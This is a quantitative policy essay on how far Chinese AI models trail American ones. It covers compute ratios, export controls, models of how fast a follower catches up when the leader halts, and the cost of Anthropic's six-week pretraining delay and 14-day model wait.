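The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China partly to slow Chinese developers down. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, a post for the research group Forethought, estimates that the US has about nine times as much AI compute as China. Yet Chinese models have trailed American ones by only about seven months on average. Whether that lag is surprisingly short depends on how much of that compute a single developer can use and how fast everyone's compute is growing.

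### Counting a country's compute

A national total is the sum of a country's AI chips, each weighted by its speed and usually measured in Nvidia H100 equivalents. Epoch AI estimates that the world had about 16 million H100 equivalents running at the end of 2025. If a tenth of them were outside the United States and China, a nine-to-one American advantage would mean about 13 million in the United States and 1.4 million in China.

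Other estimates are mostly lower. *Why America Wins* (2025), by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, puts the US share of the world's advanced chips at 75 percent and China's at 15 percent. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) puts the shares at 77 and 12 percent. In Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, Dan Wang of the Hoover Institution uses a US-to-China ratio of seven to one.

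| Source | Date | American compute as a multiple of China's |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | 2024 | 5 |
| RAND | May 2025 | 6.4 |
| Parrack | October 2026 | About 9 |
| Wang | November 2026 | About 7 |
| Study cited by Anthropic | If the US tightens controls | About 11 |

Some of the spread comes from uncertainty, but the ratio has probably also risen. AI Futures Project reports that Chinese companies spent about a quarter as much as American ones on AI chips in 2025, and estimates that export controls made their compute 60 percent more expensive. Those figures imply they bought less than a sixth as much computing power. A country that had a fifth of the American stock and bought a sixth as much each year would slowly fall further behind.

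The count also depends on whether it assigns chips to countries by location or by user. Anthropic cites a Financial Times report that Alibaba and ByteDance train their flagship models on American chips in Southeast Asian data centres. A count by location leaves those chips out of China's total.

### What one developer can use

No single American developer has all of the country's chips. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's 1.7 million H100 equivalents made up 10 to 15 percent of the world's working supply at the end of 2025. The five best-supplied American developers together probably had less than half of that supply. Google owned about a quarter of the world's AI compute, but much of it served cloud customers, and some of the rest went to jobs such as recommending videos. Meta also needs a large share of its chips to choose which posts and advertisements to show users.

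China's compute is also divided among developers. AI Futures Project put DeepSeek's share of world compute at barely 1 percent in 2025, compared with 5 to 10 percent for OpenAI. Parrack puts a leading American developer's compute at only about 3.5 times that of a Chinese counterpart. A ratio that low fits one of China's technology giants better than DeepSeek or MiniMax, which has one thirty-fifth of OpenAI's research compute.

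### Converting compute into months

Effective compute is the amount of computing power multiplied by how much the algorithms get out of it. Suppose the leader's effective compute grows by a factor of *G* each year, and the follower uses the same algorithms with 1/*r* of the leader's compute. The leader had 1/*G^L* of its present effective compute *L* years ago. The follower is level with that earlier position when the two fractions are equal:

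*G^L = r, so L = ln r ÷ ln G*

Here ln is the natural logarithm. Amodei's estimate of falling costs led to a similar formula with a *G* of four, but that version assumed neither side was adding chips. Epoch AI estimates that the world's AI compute tripled in 2025 and that OpenAI's has been growing about fourfold a year.

Algorithmic progress is harder to estimate. Amodei's fourfold annual fall in costs includes both better methods and better hardware. Chips have become about 30 percent more cost-effective each year, according to Epoch AI, so better methods account for roughly a threefold annual improvement. *G* is then about 9 for a country and 12 for a leading developer.

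| Comparison | *r* | Lag from chip growth alone | Lag with algorithmic progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| The United States and China | 9 | 24 months | 12 months |
| Leading American developer and Parrack's Chinese counterpart | 3.5 | 11 months | 6 months |
| Leading American developer and one with a tenth of its compute | 10 | 20 months | 11 months |

Faster progress shortens the lag because the follower gets the better algorithms too. The leader's advantage in effective compute stays at 3.5 to one, but the leader passed the follower's present level more recently.

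If the follower gets each algorithmic improvement six months late, the lag grows by a little under three months, to almost nine months for Parrack's pair. The lag is less sensitive to the pace of algorithmic progress. It would be seven months if methods improved twofold a year and five months if they improved fivefold.

### Why the measured lag is shorter than nine to one suggests

The national compute ratio implies a lag of 12 months even after accounting for algorithmic progress, but the measured average is seven. At a *G* of 12, a seven-month lag corresponds to a compute ratio of about 4.3. That is much closer to Parrack's ratio for two developers than to the ratio for two countries, so the division of American compute among many users explains a good part of the difference between the implied and measured lags. RAND similarly points out that even American companies used only a fraction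 of their compute to train frontier models, so a country with much less compute can still train competitive ones.

That can't be the whole explanation. Several of the Chinese models that set records came from Moonshot, Z.ai and DeepSeek, which are smaller than Alibaba or ByteDance. If these three developers had about a tenth of the leader's compute, they should have been 11 months behind.

tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, split Chinese capability into a homegrown part, from domestic chips, talent and data, and a part derived from the United States. The second part includes smuggled chips, bought RL environments, distillation, espionage and help from American models in doing research. The formula covers only shared algorithms. If distillation cut the compute a follower needs by a factor of three, a tenfold disadvantage would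 act like one of 3.3, and the lag would fall from 11 months to just under six.

Epoch AI thinks distillation is the most plausible way for a developer with little compute to keep up. It doubts that such developers invent better methods faster, since testing new methods takes compute. Some inventions, such as the transformer design behind today's language models, also help more at larger scale. Developers with few chips do have a stronger reason to try risky ideas that could save compute, because they lose less than a leader would if a training run fails.

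Serving customers also uses compute, which leaves less for research. If an American leader used 60 percent of its compute for research and a Chinese follower used 90 percent, a tenfold gap in total compute would be less than sevenfold in research compute, and the lag would drop from 11 months to nine. Releasing open weights can help a follower keep more of its compute for research, because other companies can serve its models. Bresnick (2026), in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models*, points out that American cloud infrastructure gives Chinese models a platform to spread.

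There are enough possible adjustments that one could easily pick a set that gives exactly seven months. The formula is more useful for estimating how much a change in chip supply would affect the lag. At a *G* of 12, halving a follower's compute adds a little over three months to any existing lag.

### Scattered American compute and a lead of three to six months

The AI Futures Project forecast that China would lag the United States by three to six months through 2028. It expected the United States to keep five times as much compute as China, but spread over many companies. China would have 15 percent of world compute. It would begin pooling its chips in 2026 and put 10 percent of world compute into one national project. The leading American company would have 15 to 20 percent, only one and a half to two times as much as that project.

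The formula converts that into a lag of two to three months. If American algorithms also reached the Chinese project six months late, the lag would be between four and a half and six months, so the forecast is consistent with its own assumptions. To be generous to China, AI Futures Project assumed poor enforcement of chip controls, almost complete pooling in China and hardly any in the United States.

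The model releases of 2026 showed little sign of such a project. Moonshot, Z.ai, DeepSeek and other Chinese developers were still releasing rival models. The lag nevertheless came out near the top of the forecast range or just above it. Diffusion from American developers seems to have had much of the effect that pooling was expected to have in the scenario.

Pooling chips could still shorten the lag. Two-thirds of the 1.4 million H100s in the earlier illustration would be almost a million, compared with OpenAI's 1.7 million, which implies a lag of under three months. But the chips would have to work together, and China's are of many types and scattered over many sites. Merging companies that compete for staff and customers would also take time.

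The first objection Parrack lists to his own case for slowing American research is that China could pool its compute. He replies that if China put half its compute into research, each leading American developer could match it with "a small fraction of its own compute". The fraction appears to be larger by the figures here. Half of China's total would be about 700,000 H100s, roughly 40 percent of what OpenAI had at the end of 2025. A smaller American developer would have to commit an even larger share.

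### Tighter controls and a lead of 12 to 24 months

Anthropic's May 2026 paper *2028* describes a much longer lead, but only as something policy might achieve. The United States would have to stop chip smuggling, close off overseas data centres, restrict the equipment and servicing that Chinese chipmakers need, and disrupt distillation. In the paper's other scenario, the United States does none of this, and Chinese models stay within a few months of American ones or overtake them.

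Under the formula, a leader needs 12 times the follower's effective compute for a 12-month lead and 144 times for a 24-month lead. The elevenfold national advantage that Anthropic cites for tighter controls would be nearly enough for a 12-month lead, provided the best-supplied developers on each side differ by as much as the two countries do.

Only a near-total loss of foreign chips would bring China close to that. In testimony published by the Hudson Institute, Feith cites estimates by the Institute for Progress, another think tank, that the United States would produce the equivalent of 6.89 million of Nvidia's B300 chips in 2026, 43 to 111 times Huawei's 62,000 to 160,000. If China got only Huawei's chips for two years while American compute kept tripling and the production ratio stayed the same, the ratio of American to Chinese compute would rise from nine to between 30 and 50, even though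 China would keep its old chips.

The implied lag would then be 19 to 21 months instead of 12. Adding the same seven to nine months to the measured lag gives 14 to 16 months, well inside Anthropic's range. This is close to a worst case for China, because other Chinese companies also make AI chips and no export control has yet stopped smuggling.

Anthropic cites an analysis estimating that the chips Huawei produces will provide 4 percent as much total computing power as Nvidia's in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. China can't buy the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips, and it struggles to make enough high-bandwidth memory. Huawei's individual chips are also slower. Feith says Nvidia's leading chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best, a gap that could reach 17 times by 2027.

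According to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, Huawei has built its own network for linking chips, which has less than half the bandwidth of Nvidia's but shows that Chinese hardware is catching up. AI Futures Project thought China might make large numbers of its own chips in the early 2030s if the United States enforced its export controls poorly, and only in the late 2030s if it enforced them well. Chinese-made chips are therefore a better reason to doubt a permanent American lead than to doubt one in 2028.

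In January 2026, the United States loosened its chip export controls with a rule that allowed exports of Nvidia's H200 to China under licence, up to a cap. *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, gives the cap as 890,000 chips and says that reaching it would raise China's processing power by more than 250 percent over its projected 2026 baseline. CNAS (2026), another think tank, estimates that the permitted exports are about twice what Chinese factories were expected to produce that year.

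The 250 percent figure probably overstates the increase in all the chips China can use. An H200 does about as much arithmetic as an H100, so 890,000 of them would add roughly 60 percent to the 1.4 million in the illustration. Under the formula, that would shorten the lag by about two months. If exports did multiply China's compute by 3.5, the lag would shrink by six months. Either way, exporting as many chips as the cap allows would cancel much of what Anthropic hopes to gain from tighter controls.

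Lifting export controls wouldn't give Chinese developers as many chips as their American rivals have, because they also have less money to spend. In written testimony to a House committee in April 2026, Kyle Chan compared Alibaba's plan to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years with the roughly $80 billion that Microsoft spent in 2025 alone. Per year, Microsoft's spending is about four and a half times Alibaba's, though the categories of spending may not match exactly.

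### What changes when AI does the research

Parrack argues that a compute advantage will be worth more as AI takes over more of the work of improving AI. A developer with more chips can run more experiments and more copies of its models as researchers. Parrack thinks 3.5 times as much compute might now make research about 1.9 times faster at equal capability. The gain is smaller than the difference in compute because adding researchers and experiments brings diminishing returns.

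Tadepalli uses a research model from Ryan Greenblatt, with exponents of 0.55 for labour and 0.45 for research compute, that helps explain how this could change. If two developers have equally good human staff, 3.5 times as much compute makes progress 1.8 times faster, close to Parrack's figure. If AI did all the labour, labour would also rise in proportion to compute, so the exponents would add up to one and progress would be 3.5 times faster.

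A difference in research speed changes how the lag behaves. In the basic formula, it stays constant as long as the compute ratio does. If the leader improves its algorithms faster and keeps them to itself, the lag grows:

| Leader's research speed compared with the follower's | Leader's algorithmic progress | Growth in lag |
|---|---|---|
| 1.9 times | 3 times a year | 2.5 months a year |
| 3.5 times | 3 times a year | 3.8 months a year |
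| 3.5 times | 10 times a year | 5.4 months a year |

These rates assume that both developers quadruple their compute every year. The last row also accounts for automation speeding up the leader's research. At the first rate, a seven-month lag in late 2026 would grow to 12 months by late 2028, which is the bottom of Anthropic's range, even without tighter chip controls.

Anthropic uses the same mechanism when it argues that a compute advantage "compounds into algorithmic advantage". CNAS (2025) similarly predicted in July 2025 that a self-reinforcing cycle would widen the gap if technical trends continued and controls increasingly constrained China. So far, measurements don't clearly show the gap widening. The lag has been roughly steady since late 2025 and may have shortened since April 2026.

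One possible reason is that AI wasn't yet doing enough of the research. In April 2026, Epoch AI described AI's contribution as maybe noticeable but not game-changing. The other possible reason is that the leader can't keep its algorithms secret. AI Futures Project says companies in both countries constantly learn from each other by reading papers, hiring staff and studying each other's models. Parrack goes further and calls the American lead "functionally illusory" if China can steal weights or copy methods. In that case, faster American research would speed up Chinese progress too, and the lag would stay close to the time it takes to copy.

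Diminishing returns also limit the effect. AI Futures Project modelled a case in which AI increases a developer's research workforce a thousandfold, with every AI worker as good as the best human researchers. Progress becomes only 25 times faster, because the workers share a fixed amount of compute for their experiments. This weakens the claim that a developer's lead will grow in proportion to its number of AI researchers, but it makes compute for experiments more valuable.

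A large advantage in talent could offset a good part of a 3.5-fold disadvantage in compute. The group therefore goes too far when it uses the same result to dismiss the idea that China could make up for its disadvantage in chips with two to four times as much talent. If returns diminish at the constant rate implied by those two numbers, four times the talent would make research 1.9 times faster, the same gain that Parrack expects from the American compute edge. More researchers alone would have a somewhat smaller effect, since some of the 25-fold gain comes from the quality of the AI workers.

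### The overseas data-centre rule as a test

Until November 2026, a Chinese developer could avoid chip controls by renting chips through the cloud, because American export law covered the sale of chips but not remote access to them. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* calls cloud access the "path of least resistance" for companies that cannot import advanced chips. The House of Representatives passed a bill to close this gap in January 2026 by 369 votes to 22, but the Senate had not passed it by May. That month, Tan (2026) argued in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* that the United States would eventually have to restrict cloud access if it wanted to keep frontier AI from China.

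A rule that took effect on 19 November requires a licence for advanced AI chips used in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The Business Times reported the same month, citing unnamed sources, that Moonshot expects the interval between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses access to this computing power entirely.

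That expectation suggests that rented chips supply about half of Moonshot's compute, since a training run of the same size would take twice as long without them. If it lost them, Moonshot could train smaller models on the old schedule, which by the formula would put it a little over three months further behind. Or it could train models of the planned size and release them half as often. Its newest model would then be six months old on average instead of three, which would also add about three months to the average lag. Either response would increase a seven-month lag to about ten months, slightly more than the nine months in Ahmed's warning.

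Moonshot released Kimi K2.5 in late January 2026 and K3 in mid-July, almost six months apart. On that schedule, its next major model would arrive around January 2027. That release would be weak evidence of the rule's impact, because most of the training would have happened before the rule took effect. The model after that is a better test. If it comes out in mid-2027 and is no further behind than K3 was, Moonshot has probably found other chips or learned to manage with fewer.

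At the same time, American developers are trying to stop distillation, and H200 exports could replace some of the rented compute. Both changes affect many Chinese developers at once, so comparing those developers with one another would help isolate the effect of losing rented chips. Those that relied most on overseas data centres, reportedly including Alibaba and ByteDance, should slow down more than those that train mainly on chips inside China. If all of them slow down equally, the loss of rented chips is probably not the main cause. If none slows down even though the licences have been hard to get, the case for a 12-month lead through chip controls becomes much weaker.

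## If the leader stops: catch-up time and Anthropic's six-week delay

Some American researchers want leading developers to slow down so that work on safety and security can keep up. The usual objection is that China would then take the lead. tilmanr and Schaeffer argue that the measured lag can't settle this, because it shows how far behind Chinese developers are while American ones keep moving, not how the gap would change if the Americans slowed down.

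*How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), published by the AI Futures Project in August 2026, puts the American lead at about four to eight months but estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted. The paper's reasoning is that much of China's progress comes from distilling American models and using algorithms that Americans discovered. If American developers stopped, Chinese developers would gradually run out of new things to copy and have to do more of the research themselves.

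The one-year figure is a judgment rather than a measurement. Lifland and colleagues think a slowdown confined to American companies could provide a year or so of extra time at most, while an international agreement could provide years or even decades.

### Gan's model of catching up

The economist Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, turns this reasoning into a formula. The follower makes progress in two ways:

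*follower's speed = a + δG*

Here *G* is the capability gap, *a* is the speed of the follower's own research, and *δ* is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month. Diffusion is fast when the leader is far ahead, because there is a lot to copy, and falls to zero as the follower catches up.

Once the leader halts, the gap shrinks at the follower's speed. If *a* and *δ* stay constant and *G* is the gap at the moment of the halt, the gap after *t* months is:

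*gap = (G + a ÷ δ) × e^(−δt) − a ÷ δ*

Setting the gap to zero and solving for *t* gives the catch-up time:

*catch-up time = ln(1 + u) ÷ δ, where u = δG ÷ a*

The number *u* is the ratio of the follower's progress from diffusion to its progress from its own research when the leader stops. If *u* is 3, diffusion contributes three times as much.

The lag follows from the same quantities. A follower that was keeping pace before the halt moved at *a + δG*, so it would need *G ÷ (a + δG)* months to cover the gap at that speed. Dividing the catch-up time by this lag leaves an expression that depends only on *u*:

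*catch-up time ÷ lag = (1 + u) × ln(1 + u) ÷ u*

Without diffusion, the ratio is 1, so a six-month lag takes six months to close. The ratio rises with *u*, because a follower that depends more on copying slows down more when there is less to copy.

In the middle of the AI Futures Project's range, the lag is six months and the catch-up time is 12 months, a ratio of 2. A *u* of about 3.9 produces this ratio, since 4.9 × ln(4.9) ÷ 3.9 is about 2. At that value, diffusion supplies 3.9 ÷ 4.9, or 80 percent, of the follower's progress before the halt and closes about 13 percent of the gap each month.

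The table follows this case through the year. It measures the gap in months of progress at the leader's old pace.

| Months after the halt | Gap | Follower's speed, compared with before | Share of that speed from diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.0 | 100% | 80% |
| 3 | 3.5 | 67% | 70% |
| 6 | 1.9 | 45% | 55% |
| 9 | 0.7 | 30% | 33% |
| 12 | 0 | 20% | 0% |

The follower closes more than two-thirds of the gap in the first six months and the rest in the next six, by the end of which it is progressing at a fifth of its former speed.

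The result depends heavily on the lag. If the catch-up time is still 12 months, diffusion supplied 94 percent of the follower's progress with a four-month lag and 58 percent with an eight-month lag. Across the AI Futures Project's range of lags, the follower's own research could therefore account for 6 to 42 percent of its progress.

### Slowing down instead of stopping

A leader that slows down keeps adding to the gap while the follower closes it. If the leader moves at a steady speed *v*, the gap settles where the two effects balance:

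*settled gap = (v − a) ÷ δ*

The leader stays ahead as long as it moves at least as fast as the follower's own research. In the six-month case, that is about a fifth of the leader's old pace.

| Leader's new pace, compared with before | Gap settles at | Catch-up time if the leader then stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 6.0 months of progress | 12 months |
| Half | 2.2 | 6.8 months |
| A quarter | 0.4 | 1.6 months |
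| A tenth | The follower overtakes after about 16 months | – |

A leader that slows to half speed is never overtaken, but it loses almost half of the time it could later stop for without being overtaken. The gap moves halfway to its new level in about five months.

The model also implies that a leader can regain some of its lead after a temporary halt. If it stopped for six months, the gap would fall to 1.9 months of progress. If it then resumed its old pace, the gap would widen to about 5.2 months over the following year, because the follower would have less to copy and would move more slowly than the leader.

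Gan also fits a fuller version in which compute doubles every six months and better models speed up research. At full speed, the leader spends half its compute on capability research. It could cut that share to about 0.9 percent and still stay ahead, but it would have almost no time to respond if anything went wrong. If it cut the share to 0.5 percent, the follower would overtake it after about 20 months.

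### Slowing the follower

Governments and developers can also extend the catch-up time by slowing the follower. Gan finds that in the six-month case, cutting either the follower's own research speed or the rate of diffusion by 10 percent adds about 0.6 months.

The two cuts are equally useful only because the catch-up time is exactly twice the lag. For small cuts, slowing research by a given percentage lengthens the catch-up time by that percentage of the lag. Slowing diffusion lengthens it by the same percentage of the difference between the catch-up time and the lag. With a four-month lag and the same 12-month catch-up time, a 10 percent cut in research adds 0.4 months and a 10 percent cut in diffusion adds 0.8. With an eight-month lag, the research cut adds 0.8 months and the diffusion cut adds 0.4.

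In the fuller version, cutting the follower's own speed by a quarter raises the catch-up time from 12 to 13.5 months, and halving diffusion raises it to 14.9 months. Gan uses these changes to represent, in simplified form, chip restrictions and better protection for algorithms, respectively.

These figures assume that the gap is still six months when the leader stops. If diffusion halved while the leader kept going, the follower's lag would grow to about nine months after a year and eventually to 12, by the settled-gap formula. Twelve months is the bottom of the 12-to-24-month range that Anthropic hopes to secure by acting on both distillation and chips.

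Chip restrictions have much less effect in this model. Halving the follower's compute would slow its own research by about 29 percent, since Gan assumes that quadrupling research compute only doubles research speed. The lag would grow from six months to about six and a half, while the compute-to-lag formula gives an increase of more than three months. Gan's increase is smaller because the follower gets 80 percent of its progress from copying, which uses no chips in the model. Real distillation needs chips, so the model probably understates the effect of chip restrictions.

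### How reliable is the 12-month figure?

The 80 percent diffusion share comes from the assumption that catching up would take 12 months. It is therefore not independent evidence that China depends on American work, and using it to support the 12-month estimate would be circular. Gan labels the share "model implied, not directly measured" and describes the calibration as illustrative.

Compute offers a partial check on the fuller version, in which a follower as capable as the leader would do its own research at only 13 percent of the leader's pace. It would achieve that pace with 1.7 percent of the leader's compute. Leading Chinese developers probably have much more than that. Parrack estimates that they have more than a quarter of an American leader's compute, and a smaller developer might have a tenth.

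Under Gan's assumption about returns to compute, a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute would do research at 32 percent of the leader's pace, and one with Parrack's ratio at 53 percent. Gan calculates several cases with stronger followers, all of them starting six months behind:

| Follower's own research speed, compared with the leader's | Share of its progress from diffusion | Catch-up time |
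|---|---|---|
| 13% | 81% | 12.0 months |
| 27% | 61% | 9.1 months |
| 42% | 41% | 7.6 months |
| 71% | 0% | 6.0 months |

A follower with a tenth of the leader's compute falls between the second and third rows, and one with Parrack's ratio falls between the third and fourth. Their catch-up times would be six to nine months instead of 12. The original 12-month figure could still be right if Chinese developers get much less out of each chip, or if their researchers are much less productive without American work to follow. It also fits a small developer better. MiniMax, for example, has a thirty-fifth of OpenAI's research compute and would do its own research at about 17 percent of OpenAI's pace.

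The evidence on distillation also points to a share smaller than 80 percent. If distillation cuts the compute a follower needs by a factor of three, it makes research about 1.7 times as fast and accounts for roughly 42 percent of the follower's progress. Published methods, staff moves and theft would have to supply the rest of the 80 percent.

The assumption that copying fades smoothly is also uncertain. A follower that stole the leader's weights would close the whole gap at once. Lifland and colleagues warn that American companies are far from being able to keep out state-backed attackers. They suggest that slowing down while improving security could even give the United States a larger lead later.

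Gan's simulations fix the follower's research programme in advance, but a real follower could spend more if it saw a chance to overtake. Lifland and colleagues think China might instead slow down, because it also wants AI development to go safely.

### Why a long pause becomes harder to protect

Catch-up time can shrink even if nobody makes progress. If both countries agree to pause research but keep building data centres, the capability gap stays the same, but the follower has more computing power to close it with if it secretly resumes research.

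In Gan's example, a follower that broke the agreement on the first day would need 12 months to reach the leader's frozen level. It would need 8.6 months if it waited a year before breaking the agreement, and 5.7 months if it waited two. If inspectors took ten months to notice that the follower had secretly resumed, the leader would still be ahead if the violation began on the first day, but the follower would have overtaken it if the violation began after a year.

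This change wouldn't show up in benchmarks, because each country's models would keep their existing scores. An agreement would need either inspections that became faster over time or limits on the chips. The effect is small for a pause of a few weeks.

### Anthropic's delay

Anthropic announced a limited slowdown of its own on 30 November 2026. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still considers a halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not be the first to build powerful AI. But he is convinced that developers need to slow down enough to handle the risks.

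Anthropic delayed the start of pretraining for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei's main reasons were to better secure the model's weights and to improve its alignment, meaning how reliably the model behaves as its developers intend. He says no safety or security incident prompted the decision.

Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from RL, pretraining and inference to alignment and related projects, Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*. It will wait 14 days before using a new model to help improve future ones, according to Gangwar (2026) in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*.

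*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling the delay "very substantial". He writes that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Six weeks would be nearly half of a three-month lead over an American rival, and 12 to 23 percent of a 6-to-12-month lead over Chinese models.

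Amodei's "rarely more than" makes those figures upper limits, compatible with the shorter lags others have measured. In October, Jake Sullivan, a former US national security adviser, put the American lead at about six months, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Jake Sullivan, Ylli Bajraktari Warn of Narrowing Gap in AI Development* (2026). Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, found on 3 December that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 93 days behind the best closed models, and Anthropic's six-week delay is almost half that long.

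Amodei nevertheless thinks the American advantage is large enough to allow reasonable precautions, and the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) agrees in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. Parrack reaches a similar conclusion based on the American advantage in compute.

### What a complete six-week stop would cost

Gan's model gives a rough upper limit on how much of its lead Anthropic could lose. If a leader six months ahead of a Chinese follower stopped all capability research for six weeks, the gap would shrink to about 4.7 months of progress. After resuming, the leader would regain half of that loss in about five months.

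A stop would be more dangerous against an American rival, which may have as much compute as the leader and depend much less on copying. With equal compute and no diffusion, Gan's model gives a catch-up time of only 4.4 months for a six-month lag. The same formula gives about 2.6 months for a three-month lag. Catching up takes less time than the lag because the rival has more chips than the leader had at the same stage. A six-week stop would use up more than half of those 2.6 months, and without diffusion the leader wouldn't automatically regain the part of its lead it had lost.

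Both calculations overstate what Anthropic is giving up, because the delay covers pretraining but not all research and development (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Delays Pretraining for Next Frontier Model Until January*, 2026). Anthropic can keep running experiments and post-training the base models it already has. OpenAI and Cursor have each released several improved models in quick succession without waiting for a new large pretraining run.

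A reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether the six-week delay was a meaningful pause, since Anthropic might have just finished pretraining other models and be ready to spend its time and compute on post-training anyway. One reply was that somebody would blow the whistle if the announcement were a cover for racing ahead. Another reader separately wrote that moving a significant number of researchers to safety work is a sacrifice in itself. An update to the compute breakdown that Anthropic published in September could show whether the chips went to RL, safety research or customers.

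### Why six weeks may delay dangerous capabilities by days

In the AI Futures Project's model, the pretraining delay pushes back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, much less than Amodei's description suggests (Lifland 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect. The estimate covers only the delayed run, not the transfer of staff, which could also slow research.

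A six-week delay could plausibly shrink to a few days because research continues during it. If algorithms improve threefold a year, six weeks of progress make the same chips about 13 percent more productive. If a leading developer's compute also grows fourfold a year, its effective compute rises by about a third over the same six weeks. The January run can use those improvements, so it should produce a better model than a November run would have, and later models may hardly be delayed.

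The next model could still be delayed by close to six weeks. GPT-4.5's pretraining probably took between three and five and a half months. A run of that length starting in early January would finish between early April and mid-June, and post-training would follow. Anthropic could recover some of the time by using more chips or shortening later stages.

### The 14-day wait

Lifland expects more from the waiting period, provided it stays in force while AI takes over more and more of AI research. The table gives the model's median estimates. He calls the estimates for the longer wait highly uncertain.

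| Measure | Milestone | Median delay |
|---|---|---|
| One pretraining run starts six weeks late | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks |
| 60-to-90-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months |
| 60-to-90-day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5 to 5 months |

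Amodei proposes the longer wait as a legal requirement for frontier developers. The estimates for it generously assume it begins in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. Anthropic has adopted the 14-day version only as an experiment.

A two-week wait can have a larger effect than a six-week delay because it repeats, and it also slows the process by which each model helps build the next. Suppose research speed depends entirely on the model doing the research and doubles every four months. A developer that has to use a two-week-old model then works at 92 percent of the speed it otherwise would. If research speed doubles every month, it works at only 73 percent. The same wait therefore slows research more as progress accelerates, which fits the longer delay to the second milestone.

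### Two different measures of delay

Amodei compares six weeks with the gap between competitors. A company whose rivals are a few months behind could lose first place and some customers if it releases its next model six weeks late, even if it catches up later. The AI Futures Project instead estimates when AI will reach certain dangerous abilities. One late pretraining run makes little difference to that date if research continues during the delay.

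Both can therefore be right. The delay may hurt Anthropic considerably while giving the rest of the world only a few extra days to prepare. It would hurt Anthropic less if its rivals also slowed down. One reader of StanislavKrym's post says that safety problems slowed OpenAI by about the same amount in the autumn, but gives no source.

Outsiders will have trouble checking either judgment. The delayed model probably won't appear before the spring of 2027, and until then its absence can't affect the measured lag. Even afterwards, a six-week delay will be hard to detect, because two Chinese releases within 13 days of each other in April 2026 were enough to move the measured lag by three months.

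The security benefit is also hard to measure, but the lead time lost determines how large it must be to justify the delay. Suppose a theft of the new model's weights would wipe out a six-month American lead. If the delay shortens that lead by the full six weeks, it must lower the chance of theft by about 23 percentage points to save as much expected lead time as it loses. If it shortens the lead by two or three days, a reduction of between one and two points is enough.
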